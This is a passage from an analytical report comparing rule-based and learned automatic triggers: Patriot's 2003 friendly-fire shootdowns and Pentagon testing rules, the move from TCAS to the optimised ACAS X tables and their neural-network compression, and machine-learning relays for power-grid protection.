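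Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the same two errors amount to one false trigger per 20,500 flights. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even this low error rate made a high share of launches wrong. To keep false triggers to 1 percent of launches in a war with nine real missiles, the batteries could have made only one such error per 450,000 flights. By the zero-failure calculation used for testing, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.35 million flights without a false trigger, 33 times as many as the coalition flew.

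These rates are rough. Many flights never came near a battery, while others passed several. With only two events, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. There is even less evidence on missed triggers, since nine successes in nine attempts suggest only that the miss rate was below about 28 percent.

### Competing diagnoses

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems also failed to share what they had detected, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between systems and more operator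 control.

Better identification would have saved the Tornado, but it might not have saved the F/A-18 if the missile track came from interference, because there would have been no real object to answer an identification query. Shared tracks might have helped in that case, since the radar plane's crew had already reported the F/A-18 as friendly.

Identification problems persisted long after 2003. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators found repeated IFF faults and degraded data links. There were more friendly-fire shootdowns over Kuwait in March 2026. Neither case should count against automatic firing logic unless an investigation traces it to that logic.

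An Army board of inquiry held the crew more responsible. According to Hawley, it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, although it also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to its summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unjustified because the crews did what they had been trained to do. The Army board itself considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

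There is some evidence that crews could catch these errors. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Riggs reports that its officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, 15 missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery near Karbala that had shot down the first F/A-18, and its commanders did not believe it. But the southern battery had more time, and the Karbala commanders had just learned how wrong the screen could be. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have greatly reduced the risk, given how little time and information they had.

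Hawley looks at earlier causes. Patriot's automatic mode, inherited from the Safeguard system, gave operators few "decision leverage points", places where they could influence an engagement without simply stopping it. The standby setting was an improvised substitute for these. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews even as it relied more on automatic mode. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

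More operator control would not fully solve the problem. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Ding recounts that the crew had reported the aircraft as descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. CNA finds that friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, and that some of these casualties came from attacks in which people identified the targets themselves. CNA recommends moving human judgement earlier, when people have time to think. For the Tornado, this could have meant narrowing the criteria for identifying missiles and planning return routes around the batteries before the war.

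Ding blames the way the Army bought its software. The contractor worked from fixed requirements, and soldiers could try the result only when it was too late to change the basic design. This helps explain why known weaknesses survived, such as Patriot's potential to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which testers had already found. Ding considers the interference harder to predict, but Riggs describes an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs, who accompanied the battalion that later shot down the F/A-18, also watched its soldiers struggle with false tracks before they crossed into Iraq.

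These explanations mostly concern different steps in the same sequence of events, and the Defense Science Board cautioned that the data are often too thin to establish exact causes. Still, people in the Army or at its contractor had seen signs of both weaknesses before either aircraft was lost, so better ways to find faults would have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

### What a learned classifier would have changed

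Any comparison with a learned classifier is reasoning and not evidence, because the batteries of 2003 used written criteria.

The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its approach. An engineer with those procedures and Patriot's missile criteria could have worked out before the war that an aircraft whose IFF had failed might match the criteria. US exchanges found the flaw in their trading-halt rule in a similar way. But Patriot's criteria were not public, and the people who wrote the approach procedures had not taken the batteries' positions into account. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal after the accident that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". People can find such a fault in rule-based logic, but only if those with the relevant knowledge see the rules and think to check for it.

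The criteria failed in conditions they were not designed for, and engineers worry most about learned policies in such conditions too. It would therefore be unfair to compare a real network with an ideal set of rules checked against every situation. Investigators and commanders could also have done much of what they did in 2003 without readable criteria.

| Action | Did it need readable criteria? | With a learned classifier |
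|---|---|---|
| Naming the wrong classification | No | Possible, from the screen or a recording |
| Establishing the mode and launcher status | No | Possible |
| Keeping launchers on standby | No | Possible |
| Withdrawing authority to fire | No | Possible |
| Finding that the missile criteria were too broad | Yes | Only by running many similar flights through it |
| Narrowing the criteria in the field | Yes | Only by retraining it or adding a written rule |

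Commanders changed their procedures within days without changing the classification logic, and they could have done the same if a neural network had been classifying the targets. Correcting the software took much longer. In 2006 the Army was still testing a new version meant to fix many of the problems from the war, according to Hawley's 2007 report. The speed of the response in 2003 is therefore a weak argument for rule-based logic.

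The last two rows are a better argument. The RAF board could say that the criteria were too broad for Iraq, and that finding applied to every friendly aircraft that might match them, not just the one that had crashed. If the batteries had used a network, investigators could have replayed the Tornado's flight with a working IFF reply, but they would have had to simulate thousands of approaches to learn which other aircraft were at risk. If the network took only a few numbers, such as speed, height and rate of descent, they might also have proved that it would not classify any approach within the published limits as a missile. But if they had found a problem, they could not have sent the batteries a narrower threshold to type in.

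A network might have avoided the errors by learning to combine speed, flight path and other data in ways that nobody had thought to write into the criteria. But a written rule could also have checked whether a supposed ballistic missile was flying at the speed of an aircraft. A network would have needed examples of the false tracks, and Riggs reports that the contractor's trainer could not get Patriot to reproduce them even for training soldiers. Without a way to reproduce the tracks in a simulator, developers would have had to train and test the network on recordings from the field, where the recorders kept breaking down.

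### The Pentagon's rules on testing

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It applies to both rule-based and learned weapons. The 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic tests both during development and with soldiers operating the weapon. The weapon must work as expected against an adversary who adapts. It must keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intends, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Failures must be unlikely and their consequences limited. The department may have changed these terms since 2023.

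If a weapon changes after its initial operational test, including through machine learning, developers must test it again to make sure that its safety features still work. The new tests must identify any new operating states and any changes in how the weapon moves between states. This check makes sense for settings such as Patriot's mode and launcher status, which engineers can list. But retraining a network might change which aircraft it classifies as missiles without changing that list.

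Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The directive waives this approval, but not testing, for certain systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. This seems to describe much of Patriot's work.

The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves much to interpretation, and it sets no maximum rate of false triggers or minimum number of tests. Hawley found that an older requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defence because nobody had clearly defined it. Developers could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for certifying autonomous weapons before the government awards a contract,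 so that the military and Congress can see where a weapon is likely to fail while they can still choose another.

Patriot's history suggests that a duty to test is not enough. In the 2006 trial of the new software, simulated friendly-fire losses and conditions like those behind the 2003 shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley reports that the request to release the software nevertheless described the system as sound and mostly ignored the crew and training problems the trial had revealed.

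## A rule-based trigger that was replaced: aircraft collision avoidance

After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army began repairing its software. Engineers working on collision avoidance for airliners found their rules so hard to change that they designed a successor, whose logic is a large table of numbers computed by an optimisation program. Regulators have approved it, so there is a record of how they came to accept a trigger whose conditions nobody wrote by hand.

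The rule-based system is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which large airliners in the US have had to carry since 1993. Its successor is ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). Both track nearby aircraft by radio and act in the last minute before a possible collision, when air traffic control has failed to keep the aircraft apart. They first issue a traffic alert, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and if the danger grows, a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. A pilot usually flies the manoeuvre, so neither system is a pure automatic trigger. But pilots must obey within seconds, and some aircraft carry out the manoeuvre automatically (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*).

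### How TCAS chooses an advisory

Suppose an airliner is flying level while another aircraft, 400 feet below it, climbs at 1,200 feet per minute. They will pass each other in 25 seconds. TCAS extends both paths in straight lines and predicts that the other aircraft will be 100 feet above the airliner when they pass. If the time and the predicted distance are both below set thresholds, TCAS chooses an advisory in two steps, described in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review of the field by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025).

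TCAS first selects whether the airliner should climb or descend. It calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates steadily. At an acceleration of a quarter of gravity and a target rate of 1,500 feet per minute, the airliner would move 461 feet vertically before the aircraft pass. Descending would leave a gap of 561 feet and climbing would leave only 361, so TCAS selects a descent.

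TCAS then chooses the weakest downward advisory that gives enough separation, for example 400 feet. "Do not climb" would leave 100 feet of separation, a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would leave 561 feet, and a descent at 2,500 feet per minute would leave 825 feet. TCAS therefore advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. The real system has many more rules, which cover uncertain tracks and specify when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory.

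Katz, Moss and colleagues cite an estimate from simulations that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. Crews often don't respond as advised. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports FAA figures that only 65 percent of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70 percent with advisories to descend.

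In 2002 a DHL cargo jet and a Bashkirian Airlines airliner collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told the DHL crew to descend and the Bashkirian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told the Bashkirian crew to descend, and they did. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. Katz, Moss and colleagues still count the logic as a factor, because it can perform badly when people do not behave as its designers assumed. Authorities later required crews to follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and engineers added more complex rules for reversing an advisory partway through an encounter.

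### Why small changes had unpredictable effects

If the other aircraft in the encounter above levels off after three seconds, 340 feet below the airliner, the advice to descend becomes wrong. Unless a later rule reverses it, the airliner will pass only 121 feet below the other aircraft.

Engineers might consider shortening the warning from 25 seconds to 20 to reduce unnecessary alerts. In this encounter, the change would also make the flight safer. The other aircraft would already have levelled off when TCAS selected its advisory, so TCAS would advise a climb and the gap would be 676 feet. But if the other aircraft had kept climbing, the shorter warning would have reduced the gap from 561 feet to 436. Whether the change is an improvement overall depends on how often aircraft level off, which engineers can't learn from reading the rule.

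TCAS has many rules of this kind, and they interact. Two equipped aircraft coordinate their advisories, so a change that reverses the advice to one crew also reverses it for the other. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, any change to the logic could affect collision risk and alert rates in far-reaching ways that were hard to predict, and even small changes needed extensive analysis. As traffic grew, TCAS issued more and more nuisance alerts.

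The need for simulation weakens one of the main arguments for readable rules. An engineer can work out what a written rule does in a given encounter. But when the trigger's output changes the behaviour of two aircraft and two crews, engineers need large simulations to find the overall effect of a new threshold, just as they would for a neural network.

People can also read a rule for decades without revising it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., about 300 feet above the ground, and 67 people died. TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. Under that rule, the airliner's crew got a traffic alert 19 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory. The Air Current explains that engineers set such limits when transponders could not distinguish an airborne aircraft from one waiting on the ground, and did not adjust them when transponders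 improved.

### Computing a table instead

The designers of ACAS X wrote a model of how encounters develop and a list of penalties, then had a program calculate the best advisory for each situation, rather than writing conditions for each advisory themselves. The version for airliners is called ACAS Xa.

A state describes the encounter at one moment with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time τ until the aircraft lose safe horizontal separation. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lists 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict".

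The transition model gives the probability of each next state. It treats both the other aircraft's vertical accelerations and the pilot's reaction time as random, whereas TCAS assumes the pilot reacts in exactly five seconds. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The ratio between these penalties reflects how many false triggers the designers will accept to avoid a missed one.

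The program finds the cheapest policy by dynamic programming, which means solving the last moment first and working backwards. For state s and action a, with τ steps left, the expected cost is

Q(s, a, τ) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′, τ − 1)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the transition model, the sum covers every possible next state s′, and the minimum is over the next actions a′. The program computes the costs for τ − 1 before those for τ, so it never has to search through whole sequences of decisions.

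The following is a simplified example with invented numbers. The variable h is the airliner's height above the other aircraft, in steps. During each time step, the other aircraft's movements raise h by one with probability 1/4, lower it by one with probability 1/4, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The airliner can climb, which adds one to h, or descend, which subtracts one. Each time step with an advisory carries a penalty of 1, and a collision, meaning that h is 0 when time runs out, carries a penalty of 100.

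With one time step left and h at 0, waiting leads to a collision half the time, so its expected penalty is 50. Climbing leads to a collision a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty is 25, plus 1 for the advisory. The program uses these results to calculate the row for two time steps left, and so on.

| Time steps left | Wait, h = 0 | Climb, h = 0 | Wait, h = 1 | Climb, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
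| 1 | 50 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 8 | 7 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4.63 | 3.69 | 2.69 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.59 |

In the last row, the best choice is to climb if the airliner is already slightly higher. If the aircraft are level, it is better to wait, because chance movements may soon separate them or at least show which direction is better. Nobody wrote this as a rule. In a larger example from Katz, Moss and colleagues, the optimal policy also delays an alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. It issues no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending could prevent it.

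In flight, the system only has to look up the scores, but its sensors do not measure the state exactly. ACAS X therefore represents the encounter by several possible states, each with a probability, and averages their scores using those probabilities. In the miniature, where lower scores are better, suppose three time steps are left and h is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Climbing scores 1.44 in the first case and 5.63 in the second, an average of 3.53, while waiting scores 2.69 in both. The system waits, even though an advisory would be better in either case if h were known. ACAS X also interpolates between table entries and adds penalties during flight, for example to discourage descending near the ground.

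### Optimised but not trained

The tables contain the solution to an explicit mathematical problem, and anyone with the same model, costs and grid of states could compute them again, whereas training a network twice can give two different policies. The Air Current calls the tables "databases developed with machine learning", which is misleading because no program adjusted them to fit examples.

Data also shaped the table, because the designers tested it on encounters modelled on radar recordings and adjusted it in response. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, this tuning took 15 months and combined manual changes with an automated search. But people could inspect the model and the costs throughout, so an assessor who thought the assumed accelerations were too mild could ask for a new table.

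The approval of ACAS X is therefore evidence that authorities will accept logic without readable conditions. It is much weaker evidence that they will accept learned policies, because the developers avoided two of the hardest problems: showing that a set of training examples covered every important case, and showing that training had found a good solution. They still had to show that their model resembled real encounters closely enough, and most of the validation concerned this.

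### The evidence behind the approval

The developers needed realistic encounters for their simulations. Researchers built encounter models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Each model usually has two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probabilities. One generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the other generates their movements from moment to moment. The links preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster.

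The simulations count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. TCAS's estimated eightfold reduction corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.125. Because near collisions are rare, engineers often generate dangerous encounters more frequently than they occur in reality and give each one less weight in the total.

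The results are only as reliable as the encounter model. Radar tracks show how aircraft flew before ACAS X existed. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too few tracks to build a model, so researchers have to rely on expert judgement.

Average risk also reveals little about how failures happen. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures directly. Their method runs the collision-avoidance system in a simulator while a second program chooses the random disturbances, such as the other pilot's movements. Reinforcement learning trains this program to look for the most probable sequences that end in a near collision. Probability matters because almost any system fails if the other pilot behaves strangely enough. The method does not need to examine the system's internal logic, so it works equally well on rules, tables and networks.

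Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X in encounters with two and three aircraft and reported the results to the developers. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, searching for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. This comparison is particularly useful when one system replaces another, because the new system can have a lower average risk and still be worse in some situations.

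Flight tests checked the simulations against reality. In two major campaigns, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which exposed several performance problems and supplied data for improving the simulators. ACAS Xa then flew in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months, which showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed adjustment. Such tests are far too few to measure the risk of collision, but they can expose faults in sensors and in assumptions built into both the simulator and the design.

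Cleaveland and colleagues report that the core table defines 29,212,664 regions between grid points, which would give at least half a trillion cases to check. A complete proof was infeasible, so they analysed the advisories instead. For an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they derived formulas for a safe region, from which the pilot can always avoid a near collision. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may also manoeuvre, within limits, whereas earlier proofs had assumed that it flew in a straight line. They proved their results with a theorem prover.

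Anyone can compare an advisory from the table with these formulas. If the encounter is inside the safe region, the advisory is safe as long as the pilot follows it and both aircraft stay within the assumed limits. The proofs do not show that ACAS X always issues such an advisory. But the formulas are readable, and because they contain symbols instead of fixed numbers, they also apply to later versions of the table.

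### Who checked what

Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers worked out the details in committees of two standards bodies, RTCA in America and EUROCAE in Europe. The design team regularly presented its safety and alert results to the committees, and other groups often evaluated the system independently. In 2018, Lee and colleagues wrote that ACAS X had recently been accepted as the next international standard. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), gives 28 February 2020 as the date when the FAA's technical order for ACAS Xa, which tells manufacturers what to build, took effect.

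The TCAS standard describes its rules in pseudocode, which manufacturers had to turn into software themselves. The ACAS X standard includes program code, and manufacturers program the lookup and load the table they are given. For certification, a manufacturer can trace its code to the standard and test it in the usual way. The evidence that the table gives good advice comes from the committees' shared validation, so no manufacturer has to explain why a particular entry is 2.56 and not 2.75.

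According to Maggard, the FAA classifies a missing or incorrect resolution advisory from the new system as hazardous, and a false one as major, which is one class lower. Software that could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning the crew must meet Level B of DO-178C. The optimised table has met this requirement, but the planned aviation standard for machine learning will reach only Level C in its first edition, so it won't yet give trained networks a way to do the same.

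The FAA does accept higher failure probabilities than it usually would for failures this severe, because pilots can also look out for other aircraft and controllers work to separate them. The case for ACAS X therefore rests partly on these other protections.

### Better in tests, but not yet in service

According to The Air Current, ACAS X produces 65 percent fewer nuisance alerts than TCAS and reduces the risk of collision by another 20 percent. If that 20 percent applied when only one aircraft is equipped, the reduction in collision risk would rise from TCAS's factor of 8 to a factor of 10.

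Part of the improvement from rule-based TCAS to ACAS X comes from better data rather than from the optimised table. ACAS X also uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions, and The Air Current attributes a drastic improvement in alert reliability to this extra information. A fair test of tables against rules would give both systems the same sensors. More data also does not make the inputs trustworthy. Smith and colleagues point out that TCAS and ACAS X both rely on radio signals that the receiver cannot authenticate, so false signals can deceive either system.

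Airlines had not yet begun to replace TCAS by late 2026. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022, but by September 2023 no one had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit. The Air Current reported in 2026 that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version. In Europe, the air-traffic research programme SESAR had judged its framework for accepting the system mature enough for a decision on industrialisation (*ACAS Xa European acceptability framework*). Aviation International News reported in its August 2026 issue that ACAS Xa was approved for European airspace but that no operators had deployed it.

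The delay seems to come more from commercial incentives than from doubts about the logic. Cam Morast, a product manager at the manufacturer ACSS, told Aviation International News that only entirely new types of aircraft would have to carry ACAS Xa. He therefore expected it to enter use between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress intervened. ACSS planned to certify the drone version, ACAS Xu, in 2027 and a helicopter version around 2029.

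After the Washington collision, the US accident investigation board recommended requiring ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. Congress has paid more attention to ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts and that ACAS X also needs. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported on 18 November that House and Senate lawmakers had agreed on requirements for it but were still negotiating the military provisions.

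The new logic would not necessarily have prevented the Washington collision either. ACAS Xa keeps TCAS's limit on advisories near the ground so that crews do not have to learn a new one. The board has asked the FAA to study whether it can safely lower that limit. One advantage of putting a written rule on top of an optimised table is that people can debate the rule without recomputing the table.

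### From the table to a neural network

ACAS Xu tells drones to turn left or right as well as to climb or descend, and its horizontal table is much larger. Seven variables describe each encounter, which gives 120 million states with five scores each. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original table was hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still exceeded 2 gigabytes. They wanted the table to be under 120 megabytes so that it would fit on existing avionics.

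Modern computers can easily hold 2 gigabytes, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. This encouraged researchers to try logic that is harder to certify.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the reduced table. Its advice differed from the table's in 2.02 percent of the 120 million states, or about 2.4 million. The advice from decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed in more than 6 percent.

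Matching the table this closely required a special measure of error, because the best and second-best scores are often nearly equal. With the usual squared error, the network kept only 72 to 74 percent of the table's advisories to turn. Julian and colleagues increased the penalty for scoring the best action too low or another action too high, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 percent. The network still disagreed with the table on 6 to 10 percent of advisories to turn, compared with 2 percent on average.

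When the network disagreed with the table, its advice was sometimes better, because its scores change smoothly between grid points, whereas the table uses the score of the nearest entry. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 18 percent fewer near collisions, and also fewer alerts and reversals. But it took 50 times as long to run, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. This solved the speed problem but created other problems, which they found by simulating 10 million encounters with an updated table.

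| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First set of small networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the scores | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| After also training with in-flight costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25 percent more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that the designers had added to "clear of conflict" to stop alerts from ending too early. The penalty made the scores jump at the edge of a narrow band of states. A table can store such a jump exactly, but a network's output is continuous, and training it to fit the jump also caused errors in other parts of the table. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it back to the network's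 output.

The other cause was the special measure of error, which widened the gap between the best score and the rest. As a result, the penalties that ACAS Xu adds in flight were often too small to change the advice. The designers could no longer adjust the network as they had adjusted the table, so they had to retrain it with those penalties taken into account.

The final networks roughly matched the table on safety. With all encounters weighted equally, the networks had 1,451 near collisions and the table had 1,472, a difference small enough to be chance. The networks issued fewer alerts than the table but reversed their advice in 16 percent more encounters.

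Simulated performance therefore suffered little, but the developers lost two useful properties of the table when they moved to a network. The table is a finite list, so a program can check every entry, and the nearest entry determines the advice for any measurement in between. Comparing the network with the table at all 120 million grid points doesn't check the network's behaviour between those points, so researchers turned to verifiers such as Reluplex.

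The table also allows local repairs. If engineers overwrite a bad entry, the advice changes only for encounters that use that entry. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from their large network to speed it up, the advice changed in scattered places across the whole range of encounters.

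## Trials of learned triggers in power grids, and the evidence from market halts

Engineers replaced the written rules for collision avoidance largely because small changes to them had unpredictable effects. An overcurrent relay's rule is far simpler, and the argument for replacing it with a learned policy is that the grid around it has changed. Overcurrent protection assumes that power flows one way, from the substation to the customers, and that a fault draws much more current than the load does. Solar panels weaken both assumptions. They connect through inverters, electronic converters that limit their own current even during a short circuit. The panels can also reduce the current that the relay measures at the substation.

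Wu, Kalathil and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Protection in DER-Rich Distribution Grids* (DER means distributed energy resources). They calculated the current at a substation relay during a fault on a line with one load and one local generator. The table gives this current as a multiple of the normal load current. A low-impedance fault is a solid contact, and a high-impedance fault might be a wire touching a tree.

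| Local generation as a share of load | Fault through 0.01 ohms | Fault through 1 ohm | Fault through 5 ohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.84 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 25% | 3.88 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 3.91 | 1.79 | 0.88 |
| 75% | 3.96 | 1.60 | 0.70 |

A relay with its pickup set at twice the load current detects the 1-ohm fault when there is no local generation, but misses it when local generation supplies half the load. Lowering the pickup to 1.5 times the load current would let the relay detect the fault, but an ordinary peak in demand might then trip the line. In the bottom right corner, the fault current is lower than the normal load current, so no usable pickup setting would detect the fault.

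### What relay engineers accepted in 2023

In an October 2023 report, Hu and colleagues, a working group of IEEE's relaying committee, oppose replacing time-tested methods based on physics with AI "without clear justifications", even if the existing methods sometimes fail. They ask why a network that uses the same signal features as a conventional relay would distinguish faults any better, and why anyone should expect a network to work if it uses abstract patterns with no visible relation to the physics. One possible answer to the first question is that a network can combine many measurements over time in ways that a single threshold cannot. The second question is harder to answer without field data.

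The group found two applications already in use, neither of which trips a breaker. One helps a utility choose relay settings. The other helps determine when a relay should reconnect a line. After a temporary fault on one of a line's three wires, the relay disconnects that wire and usually reconnects it within a second. But the two live wires can keep a small arc burning on the disconnected one, and if the relay reconnects it too early, the fault returns. A neural network, with only nine units in the report's example, uses the voltage on the disconnected wire to estimate whether the arc has gone out. The relay combines the network's output with those of conventional methods, which reduces the risk from a network error.

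Hu and colleagues listed only the applications they knew of, so a utility may let a learned model trip a breaker on its own without appearing in their report. They described widespread use as still at a very early stage. They advised utilities to run a new system in monitoring mode first, start at non-critical points of the grid, keep a backup, and regularly compare the system with a conventional one. They also suggested updating the report every three or four years.

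Much of their caution is about error rates and scarce training data. A learned scheme that was right 99.9 percent of the time would still operate wrongly or fail to operate dozens of times a day if utilities installed it across a major grid. Existing relays do much better. Real faults are also too rare to supply much training data. China's State Grid had about 2,000 faults in a year on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line, or one per 310 kilometres. At that rate, a 31-kilometre line would average one fault every ten years.

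Developers therefore train on simulated faults, but Hu and colleagues report that real faults often look different. Conventional relays may also fail on real faults, but they fail "predictably", and engineers can more easily work out why. Utilities could test a relay by deliberately creating real faults, but these tests are expensive and can damage equipment, and many utilities are giving them up.

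### Networks that identify faults

*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2025) covers 119 studies published between 2020 and 2024. The models were often highly accurate on simulated data, but few researchers had validated them under real conditions. The studies also used such different data and measures that their results are hard to compare.

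Researchers can break the sensors in a simulator. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) simulated 9,023 faults on a 90-kilovolt grid with eight relays. Each relay recorded the voltage and current on three phases, the three alternating currents that a power line carries, at 6,400 samples per second. The team trained small neural networks with two hidden layers on 50-millisecond stretches of these 48 signals. One network identified which of ten types of short circuit had occurred, if any, and another estimated the fault's position along the line, but neither decided whether to trip a relay.

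The researchers then removed or degraded some of the measurements. The table gives the average error in the fault's position and the F1 score for the fault type. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Condition | F1 score for fault type | Position error, as a share of line length |
|---|---|---|
| Complete measurements | 0.990 | 7.8% |
| All currents missing | 0.990 | 13.4% |
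| All voltages missing | 0.990 | 20.6% |
| One phase missing | 0.85 to 0.87 | About 9.8% |
| Central substation missing | At least 0.985 | 15.9% |
| 100 samples per second | 0.894 | 14.7% |
| Gap of up to 20 milliseconds | 0.986 to 0.990 | 7.5% to 7.7% |

The network identifies the fault type almost as well after losing all its voltage measurements, which are half its inputs, but makes many more mistakes after losing one phase, which is only a third. The researchers think this is because it relies on comparing the phases with one another. That makes sense in hindsight, but nobody had written it as a requirement, and the team discovered it only by removing each group of sensors in turn. The designer of a conventional relay can see from a rule which measurements it needs and block the rule when one of them fails.

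The paper does not make clear whether the team retrained the networks for each kind of damage. If so, the figures describe networks prepared for the failure, and a sensor that broke unexpectedly in service could do more harm. The experiment used only one grid, and the only events were short circuits. A relay must also stay closed during events that merely resemble a fault, which the experiment did not test.

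### Policies that decide when to trip

Wu and colleagues trained a relay that itself decides whether to trip. They used reinforcement learning on a simulated distribution feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to customers. The relay measured only the local current and stored recent values. In training, it received a large reward for tripping on a fault in its area, a large penalty for a false trip and a small penalty for staying closed during a fault. Each run used a random combination of load, solar output and fault, with solar capacity at up to 30 percent of the load.

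The learned relay made no false trips in 5,000 runs without a fault and missed 16 faults (0.32 percent) in 5,000 runs with one. A conventional overcurrent relay also made no false trips but missed 773 faults (15.46 percent). The learned relay nearly always responded within 4 milliseconds.

This comparison favors the learned relay, because the researchers had chosen the conventional relay's pickup setting for a feeder without local generation. On such a feeder, with constant load, the conventional relay missed only 21 of 5,000 faults, or 0.42 percent. Each relay worked well under the conditions it was designed for, so performance outside those conditions is a better test. When solar capacity rose up to 30 percent beyond the range used in training, the learned relay's failure rate increased to 0.88 percent, while the conventional relay's reached 22.9 percent. The learned relay did have an advantage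 in this simulation, though an engineer would normally change the conventional relay's settings before conditions had shifted that far.

The absence of false trips in 5,000 runs is weaker evidence than it looks. By the zero-failure calculation, it supports a false-trip rate below about 6 in 10,000 runs. Each run represents a short stretch of operation, and a real relay goes through many such stretches every day.

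A more recent trial found a serious problem with false trips. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection*, Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to protect all 15 line segments of a simulated grid. The policy receives measurements from almost every line end and, 9,600 times a second, either trips one of the lines or waits. It learned offline, from a fixed archive of simulations, so it could not try actions to see their effects. The training method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the scores of actions that have little support in the archive.

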